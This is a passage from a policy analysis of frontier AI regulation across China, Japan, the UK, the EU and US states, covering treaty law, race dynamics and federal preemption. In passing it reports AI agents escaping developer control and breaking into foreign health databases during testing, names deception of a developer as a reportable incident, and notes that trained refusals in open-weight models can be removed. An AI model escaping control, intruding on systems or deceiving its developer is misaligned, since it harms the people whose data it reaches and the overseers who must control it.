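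None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding. The strictest document, a 2026 guideline on how the government buys generative AI, requires testing before release and again after a major update, but only from companies that sell to the state. A Japanese expert warned the researchers not to take the provisions' non-binding status at face value, because companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The warning is fair for firms that depend on Japanese ministries, but it's less obvious that a developer in San Francisco would read a guideline the same way.

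The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and is probably the most experienced government body doing so. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and can't compel a developer to change one. The UK has twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI, but they come from its laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the company that built the model.

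### China

China has had binding rules for generative AI for longer than the EU or any American state. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Providers are responsible for their models' output, which must reflect "core socialist values". Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to closer monitoring of AI risks but imposes no specific duties on frontier developers.

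China's rules are in one way stricter than any in the West, because officials review a service before the public can use it. But they mainly concern what a model tells Chinese users, and much less whether it could help to build a weapon or escape its developer's control. They also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the mainland public, so they would not cover a break-in during internal testing like those at the American companies.

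China's government plans to go further. In early November 2026 officials announced safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to deployment, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, describes the protections as partly a response to the possibility that AI could escape human control. Such rules would bring China much closer to what the Western laws cover. The reports include no timetable or text of the rules, so it is too early to call this convergence.

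China is more active in technical standards, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish for anyone to adopt. Its industry ministry counts nearly 200 key domestic AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). China also leads the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular applications such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. One document, which China drew up with several other countries, is a guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning. If other countries adopt these standards, China will have spread rules abroad without relying on its market. Very few of the standards seem to concern frontier risk.

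### Do Western laws reach Chinese developers?

China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, estimates that open models match a new frontier capability after about six months. A rule that bound only American companies would therefore delay the spread of a new capability by about six months.

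The AI Act legally covers these developers. According to CEPS, the Act's systemic-risk duties apply to a company outside the EU that places a model on the European market, and the Commission's guidelines count putting the weights in a public repository as one way of doing so. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 has no territorial limit, and Alibaba's revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold.

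A developer that gets good results from less computation, however, can stay below a compute threshold for a long time. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet the model competed with the best American ones of its day. Newer Chinese models have probably used more. In the EU, the Commission could still designate a model that falls below the threshold.

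Enforcement is harder still. No Chinese developer was on the first list of companies that had signed the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in August 2025. The only companies the Commission is known to be investigating over this year's break-ins are American.

Italy has already tried to regulate a Chinese developer under data protection law. In January 2025 its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. The companies behind the chatbot answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

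Chinese rules reach foreigners through open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1 tended to avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even when someone ran it on a computer in America, because DeepSeek had trained it to. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove the censorship and published the result. A duty that shapes training therefore travels with an open-weight model, but only until someone with modest resources removes the trained behavior. The same goes for a refusal to help with weapons.

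The Brussels effect depends on companies that would lose a lot by leaving the European market. A Chinese developer that gives away its model weights has little revenue there to lose. The Commission could order it to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

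## What do governments owe one another when their laws merely match?

If Alibaba put a dangerous model on the European market, the European Commission could fine the company, but the AI Act would give the Commission no claim against China. The American laws work the same way. California's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks SB 53, but the French government can't, even if the danger is in France.

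Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that most international instruments address governments, while an EU regulation directly binds everyone operating in the EU market, including companies. The AI Act is therefore better than most international texts at controlling companies, but it does not help against a foreign government that fails to control its own companies.

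EU governments owe it to one another to apply the AI Act, because the Act rests on the EU's founding treaties. If a member state refused to apply its part, the Commission or another member state could take it to the EU's Court of Justice. One of the four converging regimes therefore exists only because 27 governments had already signed a treaty. No such obligation exists between the EU and the American states, or between either of them and the rest of the world.

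### Agreements must be kept

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for treaties. According to its preamble, the principle that agreements must be kept is "universally recognized". (The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as binding.) Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith, and under Article 27, a party can't use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Trans-Lex, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, 1969).

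Suppose the United States and the EU agreed by treaty that each would make its developers report an escaped AI agent within 72 hours and would pass the report to the other. If Congress then displaced the state laws that require such reports and put nothing in their place, the United States would be in breach. The US Constitution may allow Congress to do that, but under Article 27 domestic law doesn't excuse the breach. The EU could demand that the United States remedy it, and could probably stop sending its own reports in the meantime. If the two sides merely had similar statutes, Congress could do the same thing and the EU would have no legal grounds for complaint.

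Article 27 has one narrow exception, for a state that joined a treaty in obvious violation of its own basic rules about who may conclude treaties.

A legal complaint has limited force because no court hears it automatically. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its authority. Most of the pressure to comply comes from the treaty's other parties, who can withhold what they promised in return and will be slower to trust the offender in future.

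### Could the laws turn into custom?

States can acquire obligations without signing anything, through customary international law. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires or permits it. The standard guide to identifying such rules is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts.

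Matching national laws amount to international custom only if states believe they are legally bound to have them. Nearly every country punishes shoplifting, yet nobody thinks a country that stopped doing so would wrong its neighbours. The International Court of Justice applied the same test in 1969, when Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to accept a particular method of dividing the seabed. The court rejected the argument because, although several countries had used the method, it found no evidence that they had felt legally bound to.

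Frontier AI laws do not show the general practice that customary international law requires. Schwab and colleagues found that few governments besides the EU and South Korea require model developers to assess risk. The statutes of California, New York and Illinois count as conduct of the United States, because international law treats regional governments as part of their country. But the federal government is trying to overturn such laws, and this disagreement makes US conduct poor evidence of a general practice.

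Matching laws fail more clearly on the belief that customary international law requires, namely that states are legally obliged to act as they do. The EU adopted the AI Act under its powers over data protection and the internal market. New York replaced its own definitions with California's, which spared companies a second set of rules. No legislature involved has claimed that international law obliged it to act. Even if a custom formed, it wouldn't bind a state that had persistently objected while the rule was emerging, so President Trump's rejection of international control at the UN might be enough to exempt the United States, the country that matters most.

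An older rule of customary law offers a better route. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The ICJ applied this rule in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. California's complaint against OpenAI describes attacks by the company's agents on foreign government databases that held health information. One of those governments might argue that the United States should have prevented the attacks.

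The argument would be hard to win. It requires that the federal government knew what was happening, and OpenAI itself noticed late. The United States also told the UN in 2021 that it hadn't found enough state practice to support a general duty of this kind for harmful online activity. But if courts or governments did apply the duty to AI, matching laws would carry some international weight as evidence of what a careful government does. A country with no rules on escaped agents would look negligent next to one that had them.

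### Promises by a single government

A government can also bind its country by making a public promise. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the ICJ over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that France would move its testing underground after that year's tests. The court ruled that these statements had created a legal obligation, although France had made them to the world in general and had asked for nothing in return. Since France was now bound to stop atmospheric testing, the court found nothing left to decide.

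A public statement binds a state only if the speaker can commit the state, as a president or foreign minister can, and intends it to be bound. In 1986 the ICJ refused to treat a remark that Mali's president had made to a journalist as a binding promise.

A government that passes a statute makes no promise to other governments. California's SB 53 regulates companies, but the state did not undertake to keep it in force, and Governor Newsom could not have committed the United States by signing it. The nearest thing to a promise came from the EU. When it joined the Council of Europe's AI convention this year, it formally declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026, annex). However, the convention lets a party amend such a declaration at any time (Council of Europe, 2024).

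A president who wanted to reassure other countries could go further immediately by publicly promising that no company would train a model above some limit without an outside evaluation. The promise would need no negotiation or ratification. But it would bind one state while leaving its rivals free, which governments say they fear.

### When is it safe to hold back?

To examine this fear, suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their most dangerous AI development or race ahead. The table gives illustrative numbers for A's outcomes, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

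| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 or 4 | 1 |

A's choice depends on what it gets by racing while B holds back. In the first case, that payoff is 2. If *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain, restraining is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good once *p* reaches 50%. If A puts the chance at 40%, restraining is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so A races, although both states would prefer that neither did. At 60%, restraining is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so A restrains. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

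Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 4. Racing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than restraining. A races even if it is certain that B won't. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and information about what B will do doesn't help. A state restrains only if racing carries a penalty of at least 1 (at exactly 1 it has no preference).

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the chance of detection. If B would catch A only a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 4 to average 1, while at an 80% chance of detection 1.25 is enough. The agreement would also probably collapse if both sides broke it, leaving nobody to impose penalties. If the penalty therefore applies only to a state that races while the other restrains, A restrains once *p* is at least 1 divided by the penalty, which is 50% for a penalty of 2 and 25% for a penalty of 4. Penalties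 thus turn the dilemma back into a problem of confidence, and larger penalties reduce the confidence a state needs.

If frontier AI is an assurance game, matching laws might be enough without a treaty. If Beijing could see that American law restrained American developers, it might put the chance of American restraint above 50%, and Washington might do the same if it could see that Chinese law restrained Chinese developers. But the present laws are weak evidence of restraint because they let each developer set its own risk thresholds. A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still race as fast as it likes. If frontier AI is a prisoner's dilemma, better domestic laws wouldn't help, because fining a company doesn't penalize the government that chose to let it race.

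### Which of the two is frontier AI?

CeSIA's textbook chapter leans towards assurance, arguing that international rules could relieve countries' fear of falling behind without any of them losing their competitive edge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that an AI much smarter than people at everything would probably kill them, whoever built it. A government that believed this would gain nothing by racing alone, and even a slim chance that the other side would restrain itself would justify restraint.

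Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 if it goes well but carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs the winner 16. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Extinction would surely cost more than 16 on this scale, so a government that accepted the 10% figure ought to be looking for a partner. Most governments don't accept it, but a much smaller risk would also change the game. The argument about which game this is therefore depends partly on how dangerous people think AI is.

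Scher and colleagues cite two essays from 2024 as examples of the opposite strategy, racing ahead while slowing one's opponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of them, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote the other. On that strategy a secure lead is worth more than a shared limit, which corresponds to the payoff of 4. (Amodei has since gone to the UN to ask for international oversight.)

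A state that races because it distrusts its rival behaves just like one that races to win, so watching governments race doesn't show their motives. Offering an agreement with credible inspections would help to tell the two apart, because the distrustful state should accept it and the ambitious one will find reasons to refuse.

Frontier AI probably involves both shared and competing interests. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could hurt the country that built it as badly as any other, so the two sides have a good deal in common on that risk. But a military or commercial advantage is valuable only if the other side lacks it. The positions are also unequal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody made other countries do the same,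 the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What the treaty drafts would add

Scher and colleagues' draft, from November 2025, supplies the confidence and penalties that matching laws lack. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council that other powerful states could join later. The coalition would forbid any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers must do paperwork, but this draft would use one to ban training. Its limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's heavier duties begin and a hundredth of the American level. Companies could keep using their existing models.

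To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they left the factory and monitor what their owners did with them. Scher and colleagues list methods including supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. States that refused to cooperate would face sanctions, export controls and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if it had to.

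The draft's low limit makes compliance harder to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that inspection is practical because frontier development needs thousands of specialised chips, which is true of the largest runs, but smaller runs need far fewer. A hundred chips, each sustaining 2 × 10^15 operations a second (about half the peak speed of Nvidia's B200), could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days. A single server with eight of them would pass the 10^22 mark in about a week. A hundred chips are much easier to hide than ten thousand, so the coalition would have to account for nearly every advanced chip in the world, which is why the plan involves moving existing chips into monitored facilities. A limit of 10^26 would be far easier to police, but Scher and colleagues think it would be too high to be safe, because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same amount of computation.

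They acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't exist.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes something milder, a conditional treaty, after reviewing drafts published since 2023. Most of those drafts regulate models above a compute threshold, which ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some reserve a higher tier for a joint international laboratory, and a few add a tier closed to everyone. Under the proposed treaty, auditors would examine models above a set threshold, along with their developers' security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risk unacceptable.

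Under such a treaty, an official outside the United States might help stop an American training run, a power that no combination of matching laws gives anyone. The treaty would also have public bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the EU's Code and the American laws leave that decision largely to the developers.

But the condition depends on tests that aren't very good yet. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says its evaluations can't certify that a system is safe. A bad result may also be ambiguous, since a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. A government whose leading company faced a halt would exploit these doubts. The 10^24 ban avoids that argument because it sets a numerical limit on compute, but it also forbids many models that are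 probably harmless.

### Armies and intelligence services

A state may race to develop AI through its army or an intelligence agency, with no company involved. The AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", if a defence ministry buys access to a model that is also on sale to the public, the provider still has to meet the Act's duties for that model, but the Act does not cover a special version made for the ministry alone.

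The American state laws have a similar gap, because their definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. Chinese officials who read all four laws would therefore learn nothing about what limits apply to American or European military AI. In terms of the two-state example, the laws can't make a rival more confident about the programmes that worry it most.

The EU left national security out partly from reluctance, but also because its treaties make the subject the sole responsibility of each member state and give the EU little power to regulate it. The Council of the European Union has applied this limit to diplomacy too. In its decision to join the Council of Europe's convention, it instructed the Commission not to discuss national security uses of AI at meetings of the parties, or take any position on them.

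Governments would find military limits hard to accept in a treaty too, though they have accepted them for other weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds armed forces directly, and its inspectors enter military sites. Only an international agreement could do the same for AI, since no legislature can regulate another country's army.

### A binding treaty that requires less than a national law

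The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to protect privacy, equality, transparency and similar values, manage the risks that AI poses to them, and give people a way to complain. The table compares the convention with the AI Act.

| | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
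|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" | Bans several, including social scoring |
| Private companies | Each party chooses between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures" | Binds them directly |
| Testing before release | Excluded, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Excluded, though lawyers dispute how far this protects frontier developers |
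| Military and national security | Leaves out national defence, and parties needn't apply it to national security | Excludes systems used exclusively for these purposes |
| Breaches | The parties negotiate | Fines and withdrawal from the market |

On almost every row the treaty requires less. A party could consider banning social scoring, decide against it and still comply in full. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it was doubtful they could be enforced. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises the "blanket exemption" for national security. That phrase slightly overstates the exemption, because national security activities are still expected to respect international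 law and democratic institutions. But governments have plenty of room to decide what counts as national security.

The testing rule is the surprising exception. Lawyers doubt whether the AI Act covers a break-in during a test. If agents being tested entered a foreign database of health records, they plainly could have interfered with people's privacy, so the convention's research exclusion wouldn't apply. A party would have to address the risk, though it could do so rather vaguely.

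The convention also creates some duties between governments. Parties must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what they have done. They must exchange useful information "as appropriate", including about risks that arise in research or in private companies. A determined group of parties could use the information-exchange article to start sharing incident reports.

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not yet bind any states to one another. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on May 15. The convention needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and it is joining on behalf of its 27 members, who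 won't ratify separately. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if the remaining ratifications came in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 1, 2027.

The EU had to change very little to ratify the convention, since the Council of the European Union decided to implement it "exclusively through" the AI Act and other EU law. Once the convention is in force, the EU will owe the other parties some law of this general kind. The EU could still weaken the AI Act's frontier rules considerably without breaching the convention, which has no equivalent rules.

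The United States would owe even less, because a federal state may join on terms that bind only its central government. The federal government would then have to tell California and the other states about the provisions within their powers, give a "favourable opinion" of those provisions, and encourage the states to act on them.

Supporters can fairly reply that a framework convention is meant to be a starting point. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained almost no firm commitments, but two years later its parties added the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage ozone. The preamble to the AI convention likewise leaves room for further instruments on specific issues. However, the countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol included the main producers of those chemicals. China, the other leading developer of frontier models, hasn't signed the AI convention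 and didn't help draft it, so it could join only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

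## How easily can the laws be changed or overridden?

Members of the US Congress have tried repeatedly since 2025 to override the state AI laws and failed each time. The EU has postponed a large part of the AI Act, but not the rules for frontier models.

### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. A federal statute can displace a state one expressly, or by implication if a company can't obey both or if Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it leaves no room for state law.

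Congress can set either a floor or a ceiling. Under a federal floor that gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could still insist on 72 hours. Under a ceiling it couldn't. (California does the same to its own cities, since SB 53 bars them from adopting their own rules on developers' management of catastrophic risk.)

Older federal statutes can override state AI laws too. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law requiring large online platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But no federal statute deals with safety frameworks or reports of escaped agents, so an opponent of SB 53 needs either a new act of Congress or a constitutional argument.

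xAI tried constitutional arguments against another Californian law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continued. Nobody appears to have obtained a ruling on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

| Federal attempt | Effect on state frontier laws | Federal rules in their place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
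| Moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years, later cut to five | None | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and threats to their grants | None | The laws still stand |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | No state laws on developing AI models for three years | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | The sponsors rewrote it |
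| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No state rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to halt a model | Rep. Trahan revised it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden, to an unknown extent | A duty of care and a power to block releases | Negotiators had published no text |
| Three proposals, December 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | A regulator that can block dangerous models | None is law |

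### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt, a moratorium, offered the states nothing in exchange. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, but not laws that help the industry. Republicans put it in a budget package, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills effectively need 60 votes out of 100.

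The vote of 99 to 1 in July 2025 makes the moratorium look more hopeless than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican collapsed. At that point SB 53 was still a bill, the RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, and Illinois had passed nothing. If a few negotiations had gone differently, there might be no American frontier laws to converge with Europe's. (The Senate's version worked by threatening federal broadband money, so a rich state could perhaps have given up the money and legislated anyway.)

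Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but this attempt also failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list those laws. It also threatened to restrict broadband funding and other grants to states that have them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that the order also asked the White House science office to recommend a federal statute to preempt conflicting state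 laws. This request suggests that the order could not preempt those laws on its own.

A president can instruct federal officials but can't repeal a state law. The task force can sue to block one, but a judge has to agree that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. One argument is that a single state may not regulate the whole country's commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight pens, even though almost all the pigs are raised in other states.

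The threat to withhold grants has limits too, since an agency can attach only the conditions that Congress has allowed. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the first Trump administration couldn't withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authority from Congress.

Six months after the order, ABC News found no indication that the White House had sued a state over its AI law or withheld money. The Justice Department came closest in April, when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado over the state's law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's legislature replaced that law with a narrower one the next month.

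The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but the Texas governor signed a narrowed law six months before the order. The claim does fit Utah, where the White House told lawmakers in February 2026 that it opposed a Republican's bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died. So the order has probably done more to keep converging rules out of Republican states than to endanger existing laws.

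The Illinois legislature still passed SB 315 almost unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state is "pretty independent."

### Trading state laws for a federal one

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. Their 269-page draft would have put most of the state laws' content into federal law and, in exchange, stopped the states from enforcing their own versions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but notes that the bill makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

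The bar covered any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it didn't cover general laws, common-law suits or rules on how people use AI, and it would have ended after three years. States could presumably have enforced their frontier laws again after that. Until then, they couldn't have fixed problems in those laws, even if many AI agents had escaped.

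The draft would have loosened some rules for developers and tightened others. It would have replaced the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in New York and Illinois with California's 15-day deadline. Its definition of an incident no longer required injury or damage, but it also omitted a model's deception of its developer. Its audit requirements were stricter than those in Illinois. Large developers would have needed a licensed outside organisation to check every six months whether they had followed their own rules and whether their safeguards were adequate.

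Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn rules that now serve as a minimum into a "federal ceiling." That objection is strongest if Congress doesn't revisit the subject, and Congress has a poor record of revisiting technology laws. Members of both parties harshly criticized the draft.

The sponsors rewrote the frontier provisions over seven weeks and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The rewrite won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. Trahan's press release, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, explains that the sponsors had narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill regulates.

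That was a real concession to states with laws on privacy or child safety, but for the frontier laws it was worse than the June draft. The clause barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targeted. The three-year limit was also gone, so the bar would have lasted until Congress removed it.

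The bill text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), doesn't define "new", so California could have argued that SB 53, in force since January, imposed nothing new. Even if that argument had failed, SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably have survived because it falls outside the three areas. General laws would probably have survived too. Attorney General Bonta could still have sued OpenAI in November under California's business and nuisance laws, but he couldn't have used a breach of SB 53 to support the case.

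State attorneys general could also have enforced the federal act, but a state's suit would have had to stop whenever the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. It could have resumed only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore have sued first and settled cheaply.

### What the states would have got in return

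The case for the FRONTIER Act was that it went further than any of the laws it would have replaced. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have had to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they kept catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defined risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed it, given the probability and size of both. This test is loose, and developers would have argued that the benefits were very large. But outside organisations would have applied the same test to every company, which none of the four existing laws requires.

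Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could have ordered a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one it used only internally. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Disobeying an order could have brought fines of up to $10 million a day. The bill counted loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, and a break-in like that would probably have been reportable.

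It would also have covered companies that the state laws mostly exempt because their revenue is below $500 million. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have needed a framework and a yearly audit if it had spent $1 billion on AI in the previous three years.

So an override isn't always a loss for safety. Ordinary violations would have cost up to $1 million a day, which for a breach lasting a month comes to $30 million, against SB 53's $1 million if a court counted the month as one violation. (Future of Privacy Forum thinks the daily formula in the June draft could work out more lenient in some cases, because the state laws don't clearly cap what a court can impose for a single day.)

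The United States would have lost the safeguard of having several regulators. With three state laws, the attorney general of California, New York or Illinois can act when the federal government won't. The sponsors' reason for giving this up, stated in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, was to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". That is a weak reason for frontier models, since New York and Illinois had copied most of California's text.

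### How the bar on state laws fell away

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating another bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting, the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Nobody had published a text, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

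Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Hashim also feared that a weak federal law would use up the political will for a strong one, which is a risk with any federal law that overrides state laws.

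By early December the main proposals had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft by three House members), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

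Dropping preemption may also be a sign of how far the bills are from passing. Republican votes seem to depend on preemption, which the proposals no longer include. Obernolte, who led the July version, isn't formally on the revised one, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. None of the bills is law, and any that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, so preemption could easily come back as part of a bargain.

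### Europe's postponement

In July 2025 more than forty European companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, including its rules for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed pausing another part of the Act.

That proposal was the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that the Parliament and the member states agreed on in May 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

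The omnibus did not change the frontier duties in Article 55, and the Commission's power to fine developers began on schedule. If anything, it strengthened the AI Office by making it the supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The original Act had already given older models a long transition. Under Article 111, a provider that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to comply. All three models that CSIS counted above the American threshold came out before the August 2025 cut-off. Companies retire models quickly, so many older models will be gone before they have to comply.

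The Commission can also change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the roughly fifteen models that CSIS counted between those levels would leave the top tier unless the Commission designated them individually. The EU and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have no say in each other's rule changes.

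### Revision in the other direction

Laws that are easy to weaken are also easy to strengthen. Illinois, for example, added audits to the text it took from California. Virginia enacted a law this year that orders a study of licensed outside verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Within five months, edits in the House changed the FRONTIER Act from displacing state laws to leaving the stronger ones in place.

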